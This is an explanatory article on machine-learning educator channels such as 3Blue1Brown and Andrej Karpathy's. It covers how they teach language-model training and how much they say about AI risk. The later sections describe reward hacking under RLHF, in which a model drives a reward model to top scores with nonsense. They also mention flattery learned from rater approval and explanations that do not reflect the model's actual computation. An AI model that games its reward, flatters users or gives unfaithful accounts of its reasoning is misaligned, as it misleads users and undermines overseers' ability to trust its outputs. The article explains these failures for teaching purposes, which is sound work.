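# Machine learning educator channels and their treatment of AI risk

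## The channels and the ideas their viewers need

Machine learning educator channels are video channels, nearly all on YouTube, that mainly explain how AI models work or what new AI research has found. Well-known examples include 3Blue1Brown, Andrej Karpathy's channel, Welch Labs, Two Minute Papers, Yannic Kilcher, Machine Learning Street Talk and AI Explained. They have little in common beyond their subject, and their videos range from animated mathematics to two-hour Python coding sessions.

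A safety explainer is a video or channel made mainly to explain why advanced AI might be dangerous, such as Robert Miles's channel. Its purpose sets it apart from other AI channels, which can discuss danger about as much. Miles teaches a fair amount of machine learning to make his case, while AI Explained spends long stretches on models misbehaving, but its main purpose is to report on new models. People who click on a safety explainer expect to hear about the danger, while those who click on a lesson about neural networks pick up any view of it in passing.

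| Channel | Run by | Format and usual length | Intended viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Blue1Brown | Grant Sanderson | Animated math lessons, mostly under half an hour | Science and engineering undergraduates, and anyone curious about math |
| Andrej Karpathy | Andrej Karpathy | Coding lectures of one to two and a half hours; general talks, one of them three and a half hours | Python programmers on one track, the general public on the other |
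| Welch Labs | Stephen Welch | Hand-drawn and animated stories, about 20 minutes, ideally one a month | High school and college students with some technical background |
| Two Minute Papers | Károly Zsolnai-Fehér | Short films about new research papers, a few minutes each | Interested amateurs, whom the host calls "Fellow Scholars" |
| Yannic Kilcher | Yannic Kilcher | Close readings of single papers, roughly weekly | People who read research papers, or would like to |
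| Machine Learning Street Talk | Tim Scarfe | Interviews with researchers, often well over an hour | Technically minded listeners |
| AI Explained | Philip, who goes by his first name | Reports on new models, 14 to 28 minutes in early 2026 | People who follow AI news closely |

3Blue1Brown is the largest of them. It had 8.15 million subscribers on March 5, 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *3Blue1Brown*, up from a little over 6 million two years earlier. In *3Blue1Brown*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) called its lesson on attention, a central part of current language models, "by far the clearest explanation I've seen". vidIQ's *YouTube Top Charts* listed Two Minute Papers with 1.69 million subscribers on September 16, 2025, and about 155 million views across roughly a thousand videos. Subscriber counts make a channel's daily audience look bigger than it is. The same charts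 show about 26,000 views for Two Minute Papers that day, so even if every view came from a different subscriber, under two percent of its subscribers watched.

The channels are funded in different ways. Sanderson, in *About*, rules out sponsorships inside his videos, though he has recruiting partnerships with employers. The rest of his funding is voluntary. On the 3Blue1Brown site, he explains that viewers pay what they choose, that most pay nothing, and that this arrangement replaced the sponsorships he took for a while early on. That may change again, since an episode of the podcast The Luba Show covers why he is now "rethinking sponsorships". Stephen Welch, in an interview for *-e^iπ to Watch*, a series on the mathematics blog The Aperiodical, spoke of turning Welch Labs into a viable full-time business, with books as a large part of it. Károly Zsolnai-Fehér, in *Two Minute Papers*, was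 already thanking supporters in 2016, after the first million views.

Philip's podcast listing for AI Explained advertises a $9 Patreon membership and his own app. It also carries what look like sponsors' links to the speech-recognition company AssemblyAI, the research group Epoch AI and 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that focuses heavily on AI risk. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and ran the computer vision team for Tesla's Autopilot. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, but his best-known lectures predate the job. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he is starting a team there that uses Claude to speed up research on training, and that he plans to return to education "in time".

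### How developers make a language model

Most of what these channels teach now concerns language models. A language model is a neural network (a program whose behavior depends on a mass of adjustable numbers) that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text and can write by repeating that step. One short sentence is enough to follow the whole process: *The kettle boiled over.*

Before the model processes the sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. One tokenizer might cut it into *The*, *ket*, *tle*, *boiled*, *over* and the full stop, then replace each token with a number. Karpathy points out in *Zero to Hero*, his course on building neural networks in code, that tokenizers have their own training data and training method. He teaches byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters (strictly,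 bytes). It finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a large sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until it has tens of thousands of tokens. Common words end up as single tokens, while rarer ones remain split into pieces.

Sanderson leaves tokenization out of his short introduction. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), the written version of that lesson, refers to words throughout. This simplification seems reasonable for a first lesson, although Karpathy traces many odd failures of language models to their tokens.

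The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, has 175 billion of them. Parameters start out random, so an untrained model produces gibberish. Given *The kettle boiled*, it assigns nearly equal probabilities to all possible next tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word *over* gets about one chance in 50,000.

Training uses the fact that the real sentence already contains the right answer. A formula called the loss measures how badly the model did:

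loss = −ln *p*(true next token)

With *p* at one in 50,000 the loss is about 10.8. If *p* were 0.4, it would be about 0.9, and a perfect prediction would bring it to zero. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. The last step is gradient descent, which moves all the parameters a little way in the direction that lowers it:

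*θ* ← *θ* − *η* ∇loss

Here *θ* stands for all the parameters, ∇loss for the list of slopes that backpropagation produced, and *η* for the size of the step. After one step, *over* is slightly more probable following *The kettle boiled*, and most of the other 49,999 tokens are slightly less probable. The next piece of text leads to another small adjustment. Sanderson and Sun describe the model receiving all but the last word of an example. In practice, developers get more out of each sentence by scoring the model on *ket* after *The*, on *tle* after *The ket*, and so on, all in one pass.

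The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, makes this parallel work efficient. It alternates attention blocks with multilayer perceptron blocks. Attention blocks adjust the numbers that represent each token based on the tokens around it, so *boiled* can have a different meaning near *kettle* than near *egg*. Multilayer perceptron blocks process each token's numbers separately and give the model more room to store patterns from its training.

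Whatever the model has that resembles knowledge of kettles comes from small adjustments of this kind, repeated over trillions of examples, and not from a rule that someone wrote. Sanderson and Sun estimate that a person reading without a break would need more than 2,600 years to get through GPT-3's training text. They also estimate that someone who could do a billion operations a second would need well over 100 million years to do the arithmetic for the largest models, which comes to more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

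All of this is pre-training, and it produces a text predictor that makes a poor assistant. Given the question *Why did the kettle boil over?*, the model may well continue with three more questions about kettles, because some web pages are full of questions. Developers partly fix this with a method that Sanderson and Sun explain well. They write the opening of a script in which a user talks to a helpful AI assistant, insert the user's question, and have the model predict the assistant's lines. The software picks each token partly at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

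The other part is post-training, in which developers adjust the parameters again. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or correct the model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. A known weakness is that an answer can please a rater without being right. Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that has to pass tests. Post-training still changes the parameters in small steps, but it pushes the model toward whatever scores well instead of toward the text that actually came next. Much of the argument about AI risk depends on this difference, which viewers who have seen only pre-training explained will not have encountered.

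### Alignment, existential risk and interpretability

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It is hard because training optimizes a measurable stand-in for that intention, such as a rater's approval, and a model can do well on the stand-in while doing something nobody wanted. The term has long been used outside academia. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explaining that the company put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks from November 2026 because it first wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security".

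Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Claims about this risk are forecasts about systems more capable, or more widely trusted with power, than today's, and counting past cases cannot settle them. Present harms include bias in automated decisions, fraud with cloned voices and machine-written hate speech. These harms already have victims, researchers can measure them, and a society can recover from them even when some of the victims do not.

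People who care about either AI's present harms or existential risk often dismiss the other. A critic of biased hiring software may regard talk of extinction as a distraction, and someone worried about extinction may find a dispute over offensive chatbot output petty. A viewer therefore learns little from hearing that a channel "covers AI risk" or "dismisses" it. Kilcher's best-known dispute was over hate speech, while the doubts expressed on Machine Learning Street Talk are mostly about existential risk, and either host's view of one subject is weak evidence of his view of the other.

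Interpretability research tries to work out what the computations inside a trained model do. It exists because engineers design the model's framework, but training sets the numbers inside it through small adjustments. Sanderson and Sun say this makes it "incredibly challenging" to understand why a model makes the predictions it does. Reading the numbers one by one is of limited help, partly because of superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons.

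### What the channels do about risk

Sanderson explains the mathematics of neural networks in his lessons and doesn't discuss danger. Karpathy gives practical warnings, such as that models sometimes make things up. The risk-related theme on Welch Labs is how little of a trained model anyone can understand. Zsolnai-Fehér is enthusiastic about how much results improve from year to year. Kilcher is hostile to what he regards as the policing of research in the name of ethics. Machine Learning Street Talk spends a lot of time on technical doubts about whether current methods lead to the feared systems at all. Philip covers models as they are released, reading each system card (the document in which a developer reports a new model's abilities, tests and known risks) and relaying its contents, alarming or not.

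Some of this spread reflects genre more than opinion. In his advice to new video makers, Sanderson distinguishes among teachers with students in school, experts who share what they have spent years learning, and journalists who summarize recent breakthroughs. He warns against copying people who work in another genre. A journalist who covers a new model without mentioning its dangerous abilities is leaving out news, but a teacher doesn't owe viewers that information in a lesson on matrix multiplication, so the omission alone is poor evidence of what the teacher believes about AI risk.

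Genre does not explain everything, and three disputes remain. One is whether understanding how a language model works is a reason to worry less about it. Someone who has followed the kettle sentence through training has seen only arithmetic and may well arrive at the next-word argument, that a language model cannot be dangerous because it only predicts the next word. Another viewer of the same lesson may notice that no human chose any of the model's billions of numbers, and come away more worried.

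Whether videos change beliefs is an empirical question that is hard to study. People who watch a two-hour lecture on backpropagation were already unusual, so a difference between their opinions and everyone else's would not show that the lecture caused it. A host's tone might affect viewers' beliefs more than the content of the lesson does, or neither might have much effect.

Another question is what teachers owe their viewers. A channel with eight million subscribers could present the case for worrying about AI to more people than most safety explainers will ever reach. But its host could reasonably answer that people trust him on linear algebra because he sticks to it, and that forecasting the future of AI should be left to others.

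## How 3Blue1Brown explains the mathematics and leaves risk out

Grant Sanderson released his lessons on neural networks in bursts. He published the first, *But what is a neural network?* (Sanderson, 2017), on October 5, 2017, and finished the original chapters within a month. The next entry in *Neural Networks*, 3Blue1Brown's dated list of these lessons, is from April 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. The 2024 chapters cover transformers, and in 2026 Sanderson turned to information theory.

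### The digit reader of 2017

In the 2017 chapters Sanderson builds a small network that reads handwritten digits. An image of 28 by 28 pixels goes in as 784 brightness values, and ten numbers come out, one per digit. Between them are two hidden layers of 16 neurons each. A neuron, he explains in 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, the written version of the first chapter, is just "a thing that holds a number". Every neuron after the first layer gets its number the same way:

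*a* = σ(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*)

Here *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the numbers in the previous layer and the *w*'s are weights. The bias *b* sets how large the sum has to be before the neuron responds, and the function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The three sets of connections have 784 × 16, 16 × 16 and 16 × 10 weights. Adding the 42 biases gives 13,002 parameters.

Before training the network, Sanderson says what he hopes the layers will do. The first hidden layer might pick out short edges, and the second might combine edges into loops and lines, so the output layer would only have to match a loop above a line to a 9. He shows how one neuron could detect an edge, with positive weights on a strip of pixels and negative weights just around it. Then he asks viewers to imagine setting all 13,002 numbers by hand, which he calls "fun and horrifying". He finds this more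 satisfying than treating the network as a "total black box", because someone with a feel for the weights has somewhere to start when the network doesn't work as expected.

Gradient descent sets the network's weights and biases, and the trained network classifies about 96 percent of new digits correctly. In 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, Sanderson examines the first hidden layer and doesn't find the edge detectors he had hoped for. The layer's weights look "almost random". When he gives the network an image of pure noise, it confidently classifies the image as a 5.

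He attributes this to the training, which used only neat, centered digits and a cost function (another name for the loss) that did not reward uncertainty. This is the closest the early series comes to a safety lesson. A system can pass its tests for reasons its designer did not expect, then fail with full confidence on an input unlike anything in its training. People concerned about advanced AI worry about much the same failure in far more powerful systems.

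Sanderson remarks that the more you dig into the network's hidden layers, "the less intelligent it seems", and he recommends moving on to better designs. The remark is reasonable for this network, which he describes as technology from the 1980s and 1990s. But a viewer could easily apply it to language models too and conclude that any network seems less impressive once you look inside.

### Counting GPT-3's parameters

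The 2024 chapters are organized around counting GPT-3's parameters. The model has 175 billion of them, in just under 28,000 matrices of eight kinds, and Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*, set out to find where they all are. Sanderson explains the choice of an old model in the spoken version, which is transcribed in Curatube's *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*. He says GPT-3 was the first language model to catch the attention of people outside the field, and that companies now keep "much tighter lips" about their numbers.

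The count starts with the embedding matrix, which turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a vector of 12,288 numbers for each, so the matrix holds 50,257 × 12,288 = 617,558,016 weights. For the sentence *The kettle boiled over*, the software looks up one column of this matrix per token.

Sanderson and Sun spend a good deal of time on what these lists might mean. Subtracting the vector for *cat* from the vector for *cats* should give a direction that represents plurality. Sanderson tests this in a simpler word model with the dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and is large when two vectors point the same way. Plural nouns score higher than singular ones, and *one*, *two*, *three* and *four* score progressively higher. A well-known example works less well than its reputation suggests. Adding the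 difference between *woman* and *man* to *king* should give roughly *queen*, but in his model the actual vector for *queen* is some way off. He guesses that this is because writers use the word for more than female kings.

After the embedding, the vectors pass through 96 attention blocks alternating with 96 multilayer perceptrons. Each perceptron expands a vector to four times its length, 49,152 numbers, and then shrinks it back. Its two matrices have about 604 million weights each, or 1.2 billion per perceptron. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *How might LLMs store facts*, multiply this by 96 to get about 116 billion, two-thirds of the model's weights. Finally, an unembedding matrix, the same size as the embedding matrix, converts the last vector into one score per token.

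| Part of GPT-3 | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 50,257 × 12,288 | 617,558,016 |
| Attention blocks | what remains of the total | about 58 billion |
| Multilayer perceptrons | 2 × 49,152 × 12,288 × 96 | about 116 billion |
| Unembedding | 12,288 × 50,257 | 617,558,016 |
| Whole model | | about 175 billion |

Sanderson and Sun note that the count leaves out the biases in the perceptrons and about 49,000 parameters in normalization steps. Those 49,000 parameters are less than a millionth of the total.

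The scores that come out at the end can be any numbers, negative ones included, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results:

*p*ᵢ = *e*^(*x*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ *e*^(*x*ⱼ/*T*)

A constant *T*, known as the temperature, controls how likely the model is to choose lower-scoring tokens. Suppose only three tokens could follow *The kettle boiled*, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent at *T* = 1, and about 51, 31 and 19 percent at *T* = 2. As *T* approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100 percent.

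The parameter count works very well as teaching. A viewer who has followed it knows that GPT-3 computes using only multiplication, addition and a few simple functions. Sanderson and Sun are also clear that knowing where the parameters are doesn't tell anyone what they do. They call the arithmetic of the perceptrons relatively simple and its interpretation "exceedingly challenging".

*A Full Description of an LLM* covers Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in similar detail, down to the 16,384 parameters in each normalization step. It appears on If Anyone Builds It, the site for a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so teachers can explain this arithmetic whatever they think of the danger.

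### Cross-entropy and the compression videos

Sanderson's next subject was cross-entropy, the loss function that developers minimize in pre-training. In the newsletter note for 3Blue1Brown's *Reinventing Entropy*, he recalls planning a single video on it in April 2026. Two months later, the project had become a three-part series on the phrase "compression is intelligence". He found this growth funny because cross-entropy takes up one line of code. The first part, *Reinventing Entropy* (Sanderson, 2026), came out on June 7 and covers how far anyone can compress language. The second, *But what is Cross-Entropy?* (Sanderson, 2026), followed on July 16 and is about how much less efficient compression becomes when your model of the probabilities is wrong.

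The kettle example illustrates that question. Suppose that in real text *The kettle boiled* continues with *over* half the time, with *dry* a quarter of the time, and with *again* and *early* an eighth of the time each. Someone sending these words as ones and zeros should give more common words shorter codes, such as 0 for *over*, 10 for *dry*, 110 for *again* and 111 for *early*. No code is the start of another, so the receiver always knows where a word ends.

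Under this scheme, a word with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. In general, a word with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. The average length is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per word. This is the entropy of the source, and no code of this kind can have a lower average.

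Now let the sender have the wrong probabilities. If *p* stands for the true frequencies and *q* for the sender's beliefs, the average cost is the cross-entropy:

*H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *q*(*x*)

A sender who thinks all four words equally likely uses 2 bits for each, and wastes a quarter of a bit per word. An overconfident sender, who gives *over* a probability of 97 percent and the other words 1 percent each, uses almost no bits when *over* comes up and about 6.6 when it doesn't, for an average of 3.3. The average number of bits is lowest when *q* matches *p* exactly.

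A language model in training is in the same position as the sender. No one knows the true frequency of every possible sentence, but each piece of training text supplies one real next token, and the model's score is −log₂ of the probability it gave that token. Over trillions of tokens, the average score approximates the cross-entropy. The loss in the first section's kettle example is the same quantity calculated with the natural logarithm, so an untrained model's 10.8 comes to about 15.6 bits. Software can use a model's predictions to compress text into a file whose size in bits is roughly the sum of these scores, so a model with a lower loss compresses text better.

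This gives the slogan some content. Knowing spelling and grammar helps to shrink a text, and so does knowing that kettles boil over more often than they boil early. That doesn't settle whether a system that has learned all such regularities deserves to be called intelligent, and Sanderson himself calls the slogan "provocative". But a viewer who understands this much will find it harder to defend the word *only* in "it only predicts the next word".

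Cross-entropy rewards a model for expressing uncertainty accurately, but only on text like its training text. The 2017 digit-recognition network had the same limit, and it classified noise confidently because its score never included noise. Cross-entropy also describes only pre-training, and two models with the same cross-entropy can behave very differently after post-training.

### What the lessons contain about risk

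The written versions of five lessons, from the first chapter in 2017 to the short explainer in November 2024, contain nothing about misuse, loss of control, or making AI do what people intend. The words "risk" and "align" do appear, but with other meanings. In the April 2024 chapter, "risk" refers to the chance that viewers will get lost among the numbers, or that a huge model will fail to train properly or will overfit its data. "Align" is used repeatedly, but only to describe vectors that point the same way.

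The November 2024 explainer comes closest to discussing risk. Sanderson made it for the Computer History Museum, for people who might never watch another lesson in the series. "No human ever deliberately sets those parameters," Sanderson and Sun write. At the end, they say the model's specific behavior is an emergent phenomenon that depends on how training tunes the parameters, which is why they find it so hard to explain a particular prediction. Both facts are standard premises in arguments that AI is dangerous. Sanderson and Sun present them as facts about how the technology works, then refer the reader to further lessons on attention.

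One other passage in the explainer touches on harm. In a few sentences on RLHF, it describes how workers flag "unhelpful or problematic" predictions and how their corrections adjust the parameters. Readers don't learn what a problematic prediction might be, or that a model can learn to please the people who rate it.

At the end of the August 2024 chapter, Sanderson and Sun promised that the next one would cover training, including the cost function, RLHF and scaling laws (the regular way in which models improve as developers add data and computing power). A lesson on the cost function appeared almost two years later. It directly follows the August 2024 chapter in the site's running order, and the next entry is a guest video by Welch Labs on image generators rather than a chapter on RLHF. The lessons therefore explain pre-training in unusual depth but hardly cover post-training.

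Viewers can get closer to safety research by following the August 2024 chapter's links to work by interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The course directory Class Central says in its listing *How might LLMs store facts* that students will "gain insights from AI alignment research", but the word *alignment* doesn't appear in the written lesson.

### Sanderson on AI outside the lessons

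Sanderson talks about AI more freely in interviews. In 2023, in *Grant Sanderson (@3blue1brown)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel first asked him whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly anything a person can. Sanderson doubted that AGI was a discrete step. He expected the gold medal to be a historic moment, much more like the computer victories in chess and Go than like the Industrial Revolution. When they met again in June 2026, for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, Patel told him that his answer had proved wise and correct.

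Much of the second interview is about whether people would understand an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Sanderson thought it would depend on the kind of proof. An AI might notice a link between two existing fields, as in a recent AI solution to a problem of Paul Erdős that borrowed an idea from probability. A specialist could then work out the rest from a one-sentence hint. Or an AI might build a whole new theory that people would have to work hard to learn. He feared a repeat of a Japanese mathematician's attempt on the abc conjecture, where experts spent years on strange new machinery that probably doesn't work. The proof might also be a thousand pages of correct steps from which nobody learns much.

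The question did not stay hypothetical for long, since a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

Sanderson once expected mathematicians to become explainers after AI took over proving theorems, but by June 2026 he suspected that AI would also explain better than most people. He thought the relationship between teacher and student would last, because students want someone they trust to tell them what is worth their time, and he called teaching "one of the most stable post-AGI jobs that there is".

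Existential risk comes up once, in a joking exchange too brief to show a considered position. Sanderson said he would probably be doing something like his current job until he died. "If the doomers are right, maybe it'll be for the same reason," Patel replied. Sanderson answered with the old joke that a man set on fire is warm for the rest of his life, said this was where he was with AI, and returned to teaching.

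Elsewhere the conversation comes close to AI risk. Sanderson imagines an AI that extends a library of computer-checked mathematics for ten years without anyone checking on it, and automated engineers that build rockets no human understands. He likes the first idea, which seems harmless when the output is only proofs. He responds to the second by saying that many people will still want to understand. One of his complaints about current models is that they flatter students with "what an insightful question" when a good teacher would say the question is the wrong one. He treats this as a flaw in a tutor, while safety researchers study it as a side effect of training on human approval.

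On October 16, 2026, he published a video devoted to the future of AI, *There's never been a better time to go into math*, which 3Blue1Brown describes as "reflections on the future of math, as an institution, as AI keeps improving." The optimistic title contrasted with the mood at the time. Four weeks later, the logician Jeremy Avigad told an audience at Carnegie Mellon University that "everyone is anxious", especially students and early-career researchers.

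Avigad was also hopeful, but he discussed safety. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) argues that people need mathematics to use AI safely, check that its results fit their goals, and keep control of their own decisions. In *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, published in Time magazine at the end of November, the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman (2026) similarly presents mathematics as critical to a rigorous understanding of a technology's foundations. Both connect mathematics to understanding or steering AI without claiming to forecast its future.

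### The case for leaving risk out

The most concrete point in favor of Sanderson's approach is that his lessons have lasted. In autumn 2025, the lesson *Neural Networks* in a University of Washington course still had students begin with his 2017 introduction. The notes for Loyola Marymount University's *Introduction to Large Language Models* recommend starting with a 3Blue1Brown video whenever one exists. Any warning from October 2017 would have predated ChatGPT by five years, and lecturers would now be apologizing for it or skipping it, whereas his explanation of the weighted sum has not dated.

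Sanderson may also leave risk out because it is outside his expertise. He teaches mathematics and is frank about where his authority ends. Asked in June 2026 what he would tell students considering the field, he said he wouldn't trust any advice he gave, and later explained, "I'm a YouTuber." Whether AI will escape human control is a harder question than whether to do a math degree. He is also careful in his own subject. The written version of the August 2024 chapter retracts a demonstration from the video because the code had a bug that viewers could not have known about.

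That care earns the trust that lets a lecturer assign the videos to a class with widely differing opinions about AI. Students can learn what a transformer does from the same half hour whether they find the danger absurd or lose sleep over it. If the lesson ended with a warning, some of those who find the danger absurd would probably discount the rest. Sanderson still presents facts that underlie the concern. He shows that nobody chose the weights and that a network can assign high confidence to a nonsensical answer, and viewers can draw their own conclusions about risk.

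Someone who spends hours learning how language models work from a superb teacher, and never hears that many of the people who build them consider them dangerous, may conclude that the only people who worry are those who haven't done the math. Sanderson knows that his influence goes beyond what he explicitly teaches. In the 2023 interview he described students who tell him he is the reason they went to graduate school, and said this makes him wonder, "do I want that?" He was already considering a video, unlike his usual ones, to make graduates think about what impact they wanted to have. The October 2026 video shows that he will step outside the lesson format to discuss how AI affects people's lives, or at least the lives of mathematicians.

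The argument for leaving out warnings about AI risk is strong for the existing lessons, but weaker for the missing chapter on RLHF. Explaining how a model comes to favor answers that raters like, and why those answers can be wrong, involves loss functions and gradients, which makes it as much Sanderson's subject as cross-entropy is. He could teach it with the same animations and without discussing existential risk.

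## How Andrej Karpathy's courses teach the limits of language models

Andrej Karpathy's courses include hours on post-training, which Sanderson's lessons have not yet covered. He explains, for example, how a model can learn to get top scores for worthless answers. He presents this material as engineering rather than safety, often demonstrating the failures on screen, and his audience is mostly people who want to build or use language models.

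Karpathy was teaching on YouTube long before he was famous for AI. In *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding’*, Roytburg (2026) recalls that a generation of competitors learned to solve the Rubik's Cube quickly from Karpathy's old channel, badmephisto. After working at OpenAI and Tesla, Karpathy returned to OpenAI in 2023, left a year later, and founded Eureka Labs, an education company.

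### Building a small GPT

*Neural Networks: Zero to Hero* begins with a derivative and works up to a language model. The syllabus on Karpathy's site lists eight lectures, about fourteen and a half hours in total. The prerequisites are solid Python and a little calculus.

In the first lecture, the learner writes a small program that does backpropagation one number at a time. The second introduces one of the simplest language models, which predicts each character from the one before it. After training on a list of first names, it generates new names, mostly bad ones. There are 27 options at each step, including a marker for the end of a name, so a model that gives every option equal probability has a loss of ln 27, or about 3.3. The learner spends the next few lectures reducing the loss.

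The third lecture introduces a multilayer perceptron that takes several characters as input at once. The fourth examines the numbers inside the network and shows how easily training fails when their scale is wrong. In the fifth, the learner works out the gradients by hand instead of using a software library. The sixth makes the network deeper. In the seventh, the learner writes a small GPT with help from GitHub Copilot, which is also built on a GPT. The eighth covers the tokenizer, which Karpathy hopes someone will find a way to eliminate.

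The notes in *Reading map* include a ninth lecture that the official syllabus omits. In it, the learner reproduces the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Much of the work is making the training run fast enough. Karpathy has since built nanochat, a stripped-down version of everything that goes into a chatbot. He called it a "ramp to knowledge" in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

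People who finish the course know what training rewards, because they wrote the line of code that computes the loss. They may also become overconfident. GPT-3 has about 1,400 times as many parameters as the model in the ninth lecture, and knowing how to write the training code isn't enough to predict what a model that size will learn.

### Why models make things up

In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, a longer video for people who don't program, Karpathy (2025) takes three and a half hours to explain what is behind the text box. He compares the successive stages of training to the parts of a textbook. Pre-training is like reading the exposition, training on example conversations is like studying worked solutions, and reinforcement learning is like doing the practice problems with only the final answers to check against. Companies hire people to write the ideal replies in the example conversations,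 and Karpathy suggests thinking of an ordinary ChatGPT reply as a simulation of one of these people.

This explains a lot about why models hallucinate, or make things up. The hired writers know the answer or look it up, so in the training examples, questions about who someone is get confident, correct replies. In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, Karpathy invents a name, Orson Kovats, and asks an old open model called Falcon 7B who that is. Over three tries, the model describes Kovats as an American science fiction writer, a character from a 1950s TV show, and a former minor league baseball player. It has learned what a correct answer sounds like and fills in probable details.

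Karpathy then explains the remedy Meta used for its Llama 3 models. Developers take a paragraph from the training data and have a language model write factual questions about it. They put each question several times to the model they are training, and another model checks the answers. Karpathy demonstrates this by testing a model on the hockey player Dominik Hašek. It names his team correctly three times out of three but gives wrong and inconsistent answers about how many Stanley Cups he won. For the Stanley Cup question, developers add a training conversation in which the correct reply is "I don't know". Enough such examples greatly reduce the problem.

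Web search helps further because the text it finds goes into the model's context, which is the text the model is currently processing. Karpathy compares the context to working memory and the knowledge in the parameters to something you read a month ago. So when he wants a summary of a chapter, he pastes the chapter in, even if the book is famous.

Karpathy suspects the "I don't know" examples work because some neuron in the network already responds to uncertainty, and the training merely connects it to the words. If he is right, a network can contain information about its own unreliability that doesn't appear in its answers. Researchers who study whether models are honest worry about this gap. Karpathy treats it as a flaw in the training data that developers can fix, which seems reasonable for errors like inventing baseball players.

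He is also skeptical of models' descriptions of themselves. When he asks Falcon who built it, the answer is OpenAI, which is wrong. He thinks this is probably because the web is full of text in which ChatGPT introduces itself. Another model, Olmo, gives the right answer because its developers put 240 conversations about its identity into a training set of about a million. A viewer could fairly conclude that a model's claim to be harmless is weak evidence too.

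### Uneven abilities

A language model does a small and roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. Karpathy illustrates the consequence with a shopping problem in the *Deep Dive*. Emily buys three apples and two oranges for $13, and an orange costs $2, so an apple costs $3. If the reply opens with "$3", the model has to do all the arithmetic before producing that token, and any working that follows only justifies an answer already given. A reply that works in steps spreads the arithmetic over many tokens. When he makes the numbers bigger, ChatGPT outputs 5 if he demands an immediate answer and the correct answer, 7, if it can write out the steps.

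Karpathy advises letting the model write out its steps or, better, having it write a program. The example also shows that a model's explanation may not describe the computation that produced its answer, which matters to anyone who hopes to supervise AI by reading its explanations.

ChatGPT also miscounts 177 dots as 161, and it struggles to pick out every third letter of *ubiquitous* because it processes tokens rather than letters. It sometimes answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers told Karpathy that neurons associated with Bible verses become active on this question, and verse 9:11 does come after 9:9, though he says he hasn't read their paper. He compares the pattern to Swiss cheese because a model can solve Olympiad problems and still fail at simple tasks like these.

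These examples date from early 2025, when some were already out of date. ChatGPT could count the letters in *strawberry*, a famous earlier failure, though Karpathy wondered whether OpenAI had hardcoded the answer. After the mathematical results of 2026, the examples don't justify inferring a ceiling on AI, but they still show why a system shouldn't be judged only by its most impressive work.

### How a model learns to game its reward

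Reinforcement learning is simplest when a program can check the answer, but no program can check whether a joke about pelicans is funny. Karpathy calculates that people would have to judge a billion jokes to do this themselves, assuming 1,000 updates to the model, 1,000 prompts per update and 1,000 attempts per prompt.

RLHF gets by with far fewer. In Karpathy's illustration in the *Deep Dive*, people rank five jokes for each of 1,000 prompts, 5,000 jokes in all. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give scores that agree with the rankings. Karpathy skips the formula, but the usual one is short. For two jokes A and B, where the person preferred A:

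loss = −ln σ(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)

Here *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the reward model's scores for the two jokes, and σ is the squeezing function from Sanderson's digit reader. Suppose the reward model gives 0.1 to the joke that the person ranked second and 0.4 to the one ranked last. The loss for this pair is −ln σ(−0.3), or about 0.85. If the scores were swapped, it would be about 0.55. Gradient descent therefore raises the score of the second-ranked joke and lowers the score of the last-ranked one.

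The reward model can now score the language model's jokes in place of people, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The jokes get a little better for the first few hundred updates, then turn into nonsense. In Karpathy's example, the top joke about pelicans becomes "the the the the the", which the reward model gives a perfect score of 1.0.

The reason is that the reward model learned from 5,000 texts that all looked like jokes. On similar texts its scores roughly match human opinion, but on a string unlike any of them the score is whatever its billions of parameters happen to produce, and for some strings that is very high. One way to write this is:

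measured score = real quality + error

Training raises the left side, regardless of which term on the right increases. At first, the model can easily gain points by writing better jokes. Once the jokes are about as good as the model can make them, most of the remaining points come from the error, so further training leads the model to texts where the error is large. This can happen without any intention to cheat.

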